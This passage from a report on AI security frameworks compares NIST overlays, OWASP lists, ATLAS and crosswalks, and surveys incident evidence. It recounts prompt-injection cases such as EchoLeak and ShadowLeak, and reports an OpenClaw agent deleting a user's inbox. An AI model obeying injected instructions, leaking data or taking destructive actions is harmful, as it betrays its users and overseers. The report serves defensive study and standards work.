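NIST (2025) released a concept paper for the overlays on 14 August 2025, with five use cases. An annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop assigns the use cases to four volumes and adds an introductory volume, NISTIR 8605.

| Use case | Planned volume |
|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 8605A |
| Generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model | 8605B |
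| Developers of AI | 8605C |
| A single agent | 8605D |
| Several agents working together | 8605D |

The concept paper's generative case covers a company's own staff using a model to summarise documents or analyse data. The shop's assistant, which reads strangers' emails and pays refunds, is closer to the agent case. NIST plans to release the volume on that case last.

Only the predictive volume has sample controls so far. One of its two example systems screens job applicants, like the CV program in the section on European law. NIST starts with the attacks in its taxonomy, maps them to controls, identifies which controls the organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to the use case. The outline develops 11 controls and proposes 48 more. Five of the 11 are already in the baseline for moderate harm, so much of what the overlay adds is the selection of controls.

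### One control before and after

Least privilege (AC-06) is one of the five already in the baseline. The outline adapts it like this:

| Part | Ordinary control | AI adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Users, and programs acting for them, get only the access their tasks need. | unchanged |
| Who or what it covers | users and programs | also names models, AI agents and training pipelines |
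| Advice on identities | general | Consider giving training, live use and monitoring separate identities. |
| Advice on access | general | Restrict each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. |
| Related attacks | none given | model poisoning and data poisoning |

Suppose the CV program has one service that retrains the model on past hiring decisions and another that scores new CVs. If both use the same account, an intruder who takes over the scoring service can also change the training data, and next month's model will favour whomever they choose. With separate accounts, the scoring service can read the model but can't change it or access the training data. The intruder can still corrupt current scores, but the damage is less likely to continue after the break-in ends.

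A good administrator could have worked this out from the original control. The adaptation is useful mainly to people who know computer security but are unfamiliar with training pipelines. It's less useful to an auditor because it only requires organisations to "consider" separate identities. It also doesn't address the risk of an applicant hiding an instruction in a CV.

None of the 11 adaptations changes the requirement itself, and only one, for vulnerability scanning (RA-05), specifies something the ordinary control leaves open. The ordinary control lets the organisation decide how often to scan. The outline adds scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, but still leaves the regular schedule to the organisation, at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment".

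The links from controls to attacks also need work. The outline links its control for detecting denial of service only to model extraction. That link is defensible because extraction can take a huge number of queries, but NIST's taxonomy has a separate identifier for energy-latency attacks, which are a form of denial of service. Someone who looked up defences against those attacks by identifier would miss this control.

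A larger limitation is that the outline assumes the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and the whole moderate baseline in place, which contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. That is realistic for a federal agency, but the shop probably has a fraction of these controls and would get a list of refinements to safeguards it doesn't have. NIST asked reviewers to suggest alternatives to this assumption.

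### A new name and a late draft

NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. As of its 20 October update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, included the concept paper and the outline but still no public draft of an overlay. Searches for 8605 and 8605A, the two volumes due first, also found no drafts.

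The October update changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. An executive order of 29 September 2026, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies don't have to revise older documents. The order doesn't change any controls, but anyone looking for the overlays should search under both names.

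The overlays are voluntary. But Mondaq's law-firm article *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that contractors have to follow the underlying catalogue under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services.

### The Cyber AI Profile and guidance for developers

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is more general than the overlays. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, apply NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of results that a security programme should achieve, to three areas:

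| Area | Subject | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | protecting AI systems | limiting what the assistant can do |
| Defend | using AI for cybersecurity | having a model sort security alerts |
| Thwart | resisting attackers who use AI | preparing staff for more convincing phishing emails |

The third area applies even to companies with no AI of their own. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft discusses what AI changes for each outcome in the framework and proposes a priority from 1 to 3. This could help a company with a small budget decide what to do first. But Megas and colleagues deliberately leave AI undefined, and their examples range from search engines to agents. The same priorities have to cover all these systems, although a wrong search result and a fraudulent payment call for very different safeguards.

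The preliminary draft dates from December 2025, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held three working sessions in April and May and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, says the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is plausible for the final version, since a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care needs a standard to compare its conduct with. The preliminary draft is poorly suited to that use because NIST may still rewrite it.

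For developers, NIST published SP 800-218A in July 2024. It extends NIST's general guide to secure software development to generative AI and other large models, and identifies which parts of a model matter for security and how to protect them. For example, it recommends that developers protect training data and model parameters against unauthorised changes, and check data integrity before training. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes mapping these practices to SP 800-53, if resources allow, so that developers could manage them with the procedures they already have.

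### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, which also published MAESTRO, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It has 243 controls in 18 domains. Most of the domains come from the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services and cover subjects such as encryption, staff and data centres, but the model security domain is new.

The matrix is most useful for dividing responsibility, because it lists which controls belong to the cloud provider, the model maker, the application builder and the customer. In the shop's case, the model maker would train the model to resist hostile instructions, the software company would restrict the assistant's tools, and the shop would decide which customer records the assistant can read. SP 800-53 is less useful when four companies each control a part, because it was written mainly for one organisation that runs its own systems.

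The matrix comes with a questionnaire that suppliers can use to tell customers which controls they have. The shop would learn which controls its supplier claims to have and could put the answers into the contract, but it would still not know how well those controls work. The total of 243 controls doesn't measure that either, because one cap on refunds may protect the shop better than dozens of controls on paperwork.

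### Google's framework and the Coalition for Secure AI

Google announced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 with six broad elements, including extending existing security to AI, adding AI to threat detection, and automating defences. These were too general to give security teams much to act on. Google later added a map of 15 risks, from data poisoning to "rogue actions" by agents. The map shows where each risk enters a system, which controls address it, and whether the company that makes the model or the company that uses it is responsible.

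SAIF 2.0, released in October 2025, extended the framework's risk map to agents and set out three principles. Agents must have clearly identified human controllers, their powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe their actions and plans. The limit on powers is the same principle as OWASP's "least agency". The requirement for observability is harder to satisfy, because a model's logged description of its plan may not accurately explain why it acted.

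Google gave the data behind its risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI, which it had helped found in July 2024. The coalition works under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Its 14 founding members included Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and PayPal, and dozens of organisations have joined since. The coalition began with three workstreams, on the software supply chain, risk governance and preparing defenders, and later added a fourth on agents.

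The coalition publishes papers and shared tools. Its paper on signing models, one of the most concrete, describes how a developer can attach a cryptographic signature to a finished model so that a customer can verify who made the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature is stronger than the hash recommended in the 2023 agency guidelines, because an attacker who replaces both the file and its published hash still can't forge the signature. It offers no protection if someone poisoned the model before the developer signed it. The coalition has also published a framework for responding to AI incidents and principles for designing agents. Members don't have to follow any of this guidance.

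### What vendors know and what they sell

Vendors that run assistants for millions of people have information that nobody else has. They can see failed injection attempts, which never reach a public database, and can test defences on the real product. For example, Microsoft developed a method called spotlighting for its own assistants. The software marks text from outside, such as by putting a special character between all the words, and tells the model never to follow instructions in marked text. Microsoft says it combines this with filters that look for injections and fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data. Public agencies would have struggled to work out which of these measures are practical at that scale.

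The commercial interest is clearest where a framework leads directly to a product. The Databricks AI Security Framework lists 62 risks and 64 controls, and explains how to apply the controls on Databricks' own data platform. Google's SAIF recommends automated defence, and Google sells security software that uses AI. A buyer can correct for this interest by asking whether a cheaper measure, such as capping the shop's refunds, would do the same job, since vendors earn little from recommending one.

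Vendors also have an interest in how frameworks divide responsibility, which may matter more. Model makers benefit if prompt injection counts as a problem for whoever builds the application, which is close to NVIDIA's position on CVE numbers. Google's risk map assigns work on prompt injection to both model makers and application builders, which seems fair. But model makers, cloud companies and security firms dominated the coalition's founding members, with PayPal the clearest exception, and small businesses that buy finished assistants had no obvious representative. NIST's overlays are a useful counterweight because NIST is not a vendor and takes public comments, but they are running late.

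### Whether the controls reduce successful attacks

The January outline doesn't give success rates with and without its controls. No study seems to compare attacks on organisations that follow any of these catalogues with attacks on similar organisations that don't. The available evidence comes from tests of individual controls, mostly run by companies.

In August 2025, Anthropic published test results for an early version of Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. The safeguards included permissions for each website, confirmation of risky actions, and programs that detect suspicious content. The lower rate is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account. Because Anthropic introduced the safeguards together, the results don't show which of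 them helped.

Test results for prompt injection defences depend heavily on who designs the attacks. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft reported that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested spotlighting and 11 other defences, adapting their attacks to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12, although the original studies had reported rates near zero for most of them. Spotlighting is still worth using because it is easy to add and may well stop careless attackers, but a company shouldn't give an assistant more permissions because of it.

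The best-supported approach accepts that the model can make mistakes and restricts where data can go. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes one such system, CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. If the manager's assistant from the section on threat modelling worked this way, a rule could stop it from sending the price list to an outsider by email or calendar invitation, whatever instructions a stranger's message contained.

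On AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces used in the hijacking test, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this protection, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, and someone has to write those rules. An attacker could still make the assistant produce a false summary. CaMeL is based on controlling the flow of information, which is already in SP 800-53 as AC-04. This supports Pillitteri and Vassilev's view that existing controls address much of the problem. AC-04 is not among the 59 controls in the predictive outline, where it would matter less, but it would be a strong candidate for the volume on agents.

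## Mapping the frameworks to one another, and who uses them

A company that takes its list of threats from OWASP and its controls from NIST needs to know which threats correspond to which controls. A crosswalk is a table meant to show this. Matching entries by name isn't enough, as illustrated by EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider's email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data.

### One incident in five frameworks

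| Framework | Entries that fit EchoLeak | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection; NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources | the method, and what the attacker reached with it |
| ATLAS | AML.T0093, getting a prompt in through email or a shared file; AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection; AML.T0067, making the model keep quiet about it | steps in the attack |
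| OWASP list for language models, 2026 | LLM01, prompt injection; LLM02, sensitive information disclosure; LLM03, excessive agency; LLM10, improper output handling | a cause, a consequence and two missing safeguards |
| OWASP list for agents | ASI01, agent goal hijack | the effect on the agent |
| NIST SP 800-53 | AC-06, least privilege; AC-04, control of information flow | safeguards that could have limited the harm |

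Only some of these labels come from the frameworks' publishers. OWASP itself cites EchoLeak as an example of ASI01. In ATLAS, EchoLeak is case study AML.CS0059, and the techniques in the table are those MITRE applies to similar attacks, such as instructions hidden in a PDF. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) used published accounts of the attack to match six of its steps to SP 800-53 and an older edition of OWASP's list.

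The rows are consistent because each describes a different aspect of the same incident. Prompt injection is how the attacker got in, disclosure is the harm to the company, and AC-04 is the control that might have stopped the data from leaving.

Some descriptions of EchoLeak use terms from outside these frameworks. Aim Labs, which discovered it, called it an "LLM scope violation", after the boundary the attacker crossed. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists three conditions that make such attacks possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. This is arguably the most useful description for a designer because removing any one condition stops the theft, as with the manager's email assistant.

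Some differences are disagreements about what happened, and no crosswalk can resolve them. Aviatrix, a security vendor, says an attack through this flaw needs no click, but it also lists "Malicious Link" and "Brute Force" among the attack's techniques. It reports that attackers have exploited the flaw, whereas MITRE's record gives no evidence of this.

MITRE also applies the labels "direct" and "indirect" inconsistently within ATLAS. Its own data, like PromptRiskDB's copy, lists Jamieson O'Reilly's direct prompts to OpenClaw as "indirect". In another case study, malware contains a hidden message for AI tools that analyse it. MITRE labels that injection "direct", although the tool would read the message in a file. As with NIST's identifiers, the choice depends on what counts as the user's own input.

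### How OWASP's numbers changed

Reddy and Gujral used the numbering of OWASP's 2023 list. The same risks have moved since then:

| Step in the attack | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions arrive by email. | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Copilot reads the email together with internal files. | LLM08, excessive agency | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| The answer contains a link the attacker designed. | LLM02, insecure output handling | LLM05 | LLM10 |
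| The answer contains an image address that carries the data. | LLM06, sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Copilot doesn't mention the email. | LLM09, overreliance | LLM09, misinformation | LLM07 |

LLM06, already ambiguous between the 2025 and 2026 editions, had a third meaning in 2023: sensitive information disclosure.

In the last row, overreliance fits an employee who doesn't know that an outsider influenced Copilot, but misinformation fits less well because Copilot's answer could have been accurate. Reddy and Gujral were already unsure about this step and suggested insecure output handling as an alternative.

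### How to make a crosswalk

NIST's 2024 guide to mapping documents, IR 8477, asks the people making a crosswalk to decide who will use it and for what, and then to choose how much detail to record. The simplest kind records only that two entries are related. A more detailed kind treats each entry as a set and records how the two sets overlap:

| Relation | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| equal | provision 12.4 of the UK code and 5.4.2-4 of EN 304 223 | They use the same words. |
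| subset | direct prompt injection in ATLAS (AML.T0051.000) is a subset of NISTAML.018 | NIST's class also includes jailbreaks. |
| superset | LLM01:2026 is a superset of NISTAML.015 | OWASP's entry covers direct injection as well as indirect. |
| intersects | LLM02:2026 intersects with NISTAML.015 | Some injections leak data and some leaks involve injection, but neither always involves the other. |

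Two entries can also be unrelated. The mapper should record whether each judgement is based on similar wording, similar meaning or a similar result. Similar wording is the easiest basis to check but the most misleading. For example, Huang and colleagues (2011) and NIST (2025) both use the term "availability" attack but define it differently.

These relations only make sense between entries of the same kind. Prompt injection is neither a subset nor a superset of least privilege, because one is an attack and the other is a safeguard. For such cases, IR 8477 has a separate kind of mapping that records that one item helps achieve another.

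Even a correct mapping loses detail that a defender needs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent that also began with hidden instructions in an email. Both map to NISTAML.015. But in ShadowLeak the data left from the AI provider's servers, so the transfer might never have appeared in the victim company's network records. A company that monitored only its employees' computers could miss the attack.

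### Why two mappings don't make a third

Joining a table that maps ATLAS to OWASP with one that maps OWASP to NIST can produce false matches between ATLAS and NIST, even when both tables are correct. For example, OWASP's LLM01:2026 includes both ATLAS's direct prompt injection and NIST's indirect prompt injection. A program that joins the tables through LLM01 will match direct injection with indirect injection, although they are different kinds of prompt injection.

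Two categories that both intersect with a third may not intersect with each other. Suppose a company records 50 leaks of sensitive information, of which 20 involved indirect prompt injection and 10 involved files stored without encryption. Both causes intersect with sensitive information disclosure, but anywhere from 0 to 10 of the leaks could have involved both.

Some chains of mappings do hold. For example, if A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. But readers can only check this if the tables record how the entries are related. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project, puts prompt injection, system prompt leakage, goal hijacking and the ATLAS technique for disguising a prompt in one row. The project labels this a mapping of broad domains, and the row is a fair list of related reading. However, a reader who treated the entries as equivalent could conclude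 that leaking a system prompt involves disguise, when an attacker may only have to ask for it.

Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compared a direct mapping between two frameworks with one chained through a third. She had a language model sort 20 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix into FAIR-CAM, which classifies controls by the job they do, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions. For 11 of the controls, published crosswalks also offered an indirect route through the CIS Controls, a general list of safeguards. The direct and indirect mappings agreed on 7 of the 11.

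Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Voicu reports a kappa of 0.463, which implies a chance agreement of about 32 per cent:

(0.636 − 0.323) ÷ (1 − 0.323) = 0.46

So the two routes' agreement was a little under halfway from chance to perfect. With only 11 controls, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 30 to 90 per cent. The test also doesn't show whether the chain or the language model was wrong, though Voicu blames ambiguity in how different crosswalks interpret the same control.

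Her other results give reason for caution about automated mapping. The model agreed well with a human expert (kappa 0.847), but it distinguished only 3 of 8 pairs of similarly worded controls in which one assesses a threat and the other resists it. EchoLeak is hard to classify because of the same confusion between different kinds of entry. The expert was the only human rater, so the study doesn't measure how often people agree with one another. To measure that, researchers could have several trained analysts separately label 50 incident reports in NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and OWASP's lists, then publish a kappa for each framework. A low kappa would mean that a framework's definitions need work before anyone maps it to another.

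### OWASP's two mappings

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language models has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine frameworks. According to Invicti, these are:

- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its profile for generative AI, AI 600-1
- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix
- OWASP's own list for agents, its list of data security risks and its scoring system, AIVSS

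SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, calls all nine "external", but three are OWASP's own. NIST's attack taxonomy is not among the nine, so the appendix does not map LLM01 directly to NISTAML.015. A reader who needs that mapping might go through ATLAS, but would then face the chaining problem.

The appendix replaces links that were scattered through the ten entries of the 2025 edition, and it states which version of each framework it uses. This is a clear improvement because readers can see exactly what OWASP compared. The mapping can still go out of date. OWASP published the list on 3 August, and ATT&CK version 20 came out ten weeks later, which left the ATT&CK column at least one version behind.

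A month after the list, OWASP published a much larger mapping, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). It connects 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU's AI Act, which makes up to 1,275 pairs of vulnerability and framework. pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk* describes what appears to be an earlier version, which had 41 entries from three lists, included machine-readable files, and still used the 2025 list for language models.

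The crosswalk should save companies work. For example, the shop could look up prompt injection and get a list of controls to discuss with its supplier. But a company doesn't necessarily comply with the AI Act just because it has a control that the crosswalk links to the Act. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and the crosswalk doesn't establish what that level is.

### Attention and use

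OWASP announced that the 2026 list passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours and that the project had more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures measure attention rather than use. Students and vendors may have downloaded the list only to study it or write about it, and people can join the LinkedIn group without using the list at all.

OWASP (2026) cited the takeovers of five former sponsors, including Check Point's takeover of Lakera, as a sign of its frameworks' "foundational role" in the AI security market, but the buyers may just have wanted the sponsors' technology or customers. In its April technology radar, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) put ATLAS in "Assess", the category for things worth exploring. It reserves "Trial" and "Adopt" for those it is readier to recommend.

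Testing tools are better evidence of use, since a company has spent money building them. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Mapping* turns the 2025 list into 40 controls, linked to pass-or-fail evaluations. Seven of the controls are for prompt injection. One of these requires the system prompt to give the model specific instructions, but an application could meet this requirement and still follow instructions in a stranger's email. The product's existence also doesn't show how many customers run the tests or change anything after a failure.

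The best evidence of use comes from rules that require or reward it. US federal agencies must choose their controls from SP 800-53, and China's national standard supports the process by which companies file their generative AI services with the authorities. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, offers a defence to some companies that discover their own violation while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile. The act also accepts other recognised risk management frameworks, but a court might not count a ranked list of ten risks as one. These rules favour management frameworks and catalogues of controls over lists of attacks, probably because auditors can more easily check whether a company follows them.

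None of these figures measures the share of organisations that apply a particular framework. A survey could estimate it, preferably by asking which edition a company uses and what the company last changed as a result. "Do you use OWASP?" would be a poor question, because a company could say yes if one engineer had read the list. Readers would also need to know the sample size, how the researchers found the respondents and who funded the survey, since a vendor that sells OWASP tests benefits from a high figure.

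The most important unknown is whether organisations that adopt a framework suffer fewer incidents. Comparing reported incidents could mislead, because many frameworks include monitoring, and companies that monitor more detect more of the attacks against them. Suppose adopters suffer 10 attacks and detect and report 8, while similar companies without a framework suffer 20 and detect and report 5. The adopters would report more incidents despite suffering half as many. Compulsory reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could help a little, because manufacturers must file them whether or not they follow a framework. But manufacturers can report only what they detect, and researchers would still have to find out which frameworks each manufacturer had applied before the attack.

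## How well the categories match observed attacks

Judging whether frameworks prevent attacks on AI requires knowing which attacks happen. Studies since 2020 suggest that attackers outside laboratories have mostly used simple tricks and ordinary software flaws, and that few confirmed cases involve the more technical attacks in NIST's taxonomy. But the records have large gaps, and for some attacks the lack of known cases is little evidence that they don't happen.

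### What practitioners reported before ChatGPT

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed the people responsible for building models and for security at 28 organisations, and asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six model theft and two adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

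Respondents named the attacks they feared rather than ones they had experienced. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to write offensive messages. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". The sample had no startups and leaned heavily towards fields such as cybersecurity and healthcare. Kumar and colleagues also called for a shared repository of attacks based on MITRE's ATT&CK, and eight months later MITRE, Microsoft and others published the matrix that became ATLAS.

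Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked about experience directly. Of 139 practitioners who answered their anonymous questionnaire, 24 said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Their descriptions break down like this:

| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other conventional attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
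| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even among the five attacks on machine learning, some are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the poisoning cases was a real form of poisoning but required no mathematics. A partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

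Five out of 139 is 3.6 per cent. If the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 per cent. But the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and some people declined because the subject seemed irrelevant to them. This probably raised the share, while unnoticed attacks lowered it. The answers are also hard to interpret because practitioners often confuse attacks on machine learning with unrelated threats, as Grosse, Backes and colleagues found in an earlier interview study, *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021).

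Many respondents to the 2022 survey had good reasons for not worrying. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) similarly suggests that concern was low because companies gave outsiders little access to their models. This reasoning is now much weaker for language models, since anyone who can email the shop's assistant can put text into it.

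### Whether attackers compute gradients

Academic research on evasion relies heavily on gradients, which attackers can use to work out how to change an input for the greatest effect. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simpler tactics. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

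The researchers then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. NIST's taxonomy cites this study on cropped and blurred pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that have been known for decades and still worked.

Real systems also differ from the ones researchers usually attack. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks that need many queries, and the attacker gets no immediate answer to learn from. An attacker who can fool one model may still fail against the whole system.

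Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, but a criminal might prefer a faster attack that uses more of them. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team needed 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in dollars.

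Apruzzese and colleagues found no concrete evidence that attackers have used gradients to evade intrusion detection, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this finding. It adds that such an attacker would rarely have access to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove attackers never use gradients. A defender sees the altered input but usually not how the attacker made it.

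Evasion is therefore well documented outside laboratories, but evidence is lacking for the mathematical version of it. More elaborate attacks are possible against a deployed product, although the attackers in the ATLAS case described in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) were researchers. They noticed that Proofpoint, an email security company, included its model's scores in the headers of scanned emails. They trained a copy of the model on those scores and used the copy to prepare evasive emails.

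### Three roles for AI in an attack

Incident counts often mix three kinds of event:

- **Attacks on an AI system.** The target is the model, its data or the software that runs it. A competitor copies the model behind the shop's assistant, for example.
- **Attacks through an AI system.** The attacker uses someone else's AI to reach something beyond it. A stranger's email makes the assistant pay a refund, and the loss is in the shop's bank account.
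- **Attacks with AI as a tool.** A fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails to the shop's staff. The shop need not have any AI of its own.

The difference decides which defences help. Limiting the assistant's permissions reduces the damage from attacks through it but does nothing about better-written phishing emails.

OWASP's exploit round-up for early 2026 contains all three. OWASP (2026) describes it as a report on major incidents between 1 January and 11 April and says that it isn't meant to be exhaustive. The website Claw Times lists the eight incidents, and SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* gives more detail on three of them. They can be sorted as follows:

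| Incident | What happened | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government breach | Attackers used Claude and other AI tools for reconnaissance and to develop exploits, and exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data. | tool |
| Flowise | Attackers exploited a flaw that let them run code in this software for building AI applications. | target |
| Mercor and LiteLLM | Compromised versions of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to models, led to a breach at a company that supplies data to AI laboratories. | target, through its supply chain |
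| GrafanaGhost | Indirect prompt injection could make the AI features of Grafana, a monitoring product, leak data. | route |
| Vertex AI "Double Agent" | An agent on Google's cloud platform had default permissions that could expose credentials and other resources. | route |
| Claude Code leak | The source code of Anthropic's coding assistant leaked, and attackers apparently used the leak as bait for malware. | unclear |
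| Meta's internal agent | The agent exposed data because of a fault in permissions or configuration. | no attacker reported |
| OpenClaw | An agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox. | no attacker reported |

None of these descriptions clearly shows a criminal deceiving a victim's model. The Flowise attack used a code flaw and the LiteLLM attack used a tampered package, both familiar from ordinary software. Claw Times describes GrafanaGhost as a way someone found to steal data, not as an actual theft. It also says someone "exploited" Vertex AI, but SC Media reports that researchers uncovered what an agent with too many permissions could do.

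OWASP's labels for the Mexican breach, which include excessive agency and tool misuse according to Claw Times, are hard to defend. A government agency that looked up excessive agency would learn to restrict its own AI assistants, which would not have stopped intruders who used their own. If the intruders had to jailbreak Claude first, the breach may also have involved an attack on a model, but that lesson would be for Anthropic, which makes the model. MITRE recorded what appears to be the same campaign in ATT&CK, which suits it better.

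OWASP writes in the round-up that early 2026 "demonstrates a clear transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation", but eight selected cases can't establish a trend, particularly when two have no known attacker and two look like research findings. Combining successive editions wouldn't establish one either. OWASP describes the six cases in its next round-up as a selection of incidents and technical disclosures, and that edition's period begins on 1 April, ten days before the earlier period ends.

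### Vulnerability records and news reports

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) used a larger collection in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They gathered 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed by an AI bug bounty platform, which pays people who report flaws. To find flaws that an attacker can exploit only if a language model takes part, five security researchers labelled each record independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

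Only 41 records, or 1.4 per cent, qualified. In one, an attacker gets an agent in the Langroid toolkit to write a malicious expression, which another part of the program then runs. By contrast, a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library lets a malicious model file run code while it is loading. The attack doesn't need any output from the model, so this is a conventional flaw in an AI product. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier dataset in which models were a necessary part of the attack for just 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities.

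About half of the 41 flaws are rated critical, a larger share than among other flaws, though the abstract and the main text give different figures for the gap. In 20 of the 41, the application runs code or an expression that the model wrote. This supports OWASP's advice to treat a model's output as untrusted, even though OWASP now lists improper output handling last.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found quite different proportions. They searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found 295. They excluded packages unrelated to such models and drew a random sample of 100 advisories, which two of them labelled using OWASP's 2025 list. Supply chain risks applied to 44 advisories, excessive agency to 20 and prompt injection to 18. More than a third of the sample had several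 labels. The two coders agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76.

The two studies' findings are compatible. Ma and colleagues started with every flaw in their chosen components, while Shifat and colleagues kept only advisories that mention language models, a filter that makes prompt injection look more common. The high share for supply chain risks also partly reflects the source, because GitHub's advisories cover packages that other developers build into their products. Both studies suggest that most known flaws in AI software are familiar types. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding weakness, but they argue that CWE labels alone don't show the model's part in an attack.

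In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents drawn from news reports, 9 per cent of incidents are attacks on AI systems or security flaws in them, the category that AI security taxonomies describe. The categories in which AI mostly serves as a tool are together about three times as large, with cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 18 per cent and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation at 12 per cent. The difference may arise because journalists find a deepfake scam easier to explain than a flaw in a software library.

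The choice of data source can determine how well the categories appear to match observed attacks. OWASP's 2026 corpus, for example, contains 6,297 vulnerability records but only 342 reports of harm, according to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026).

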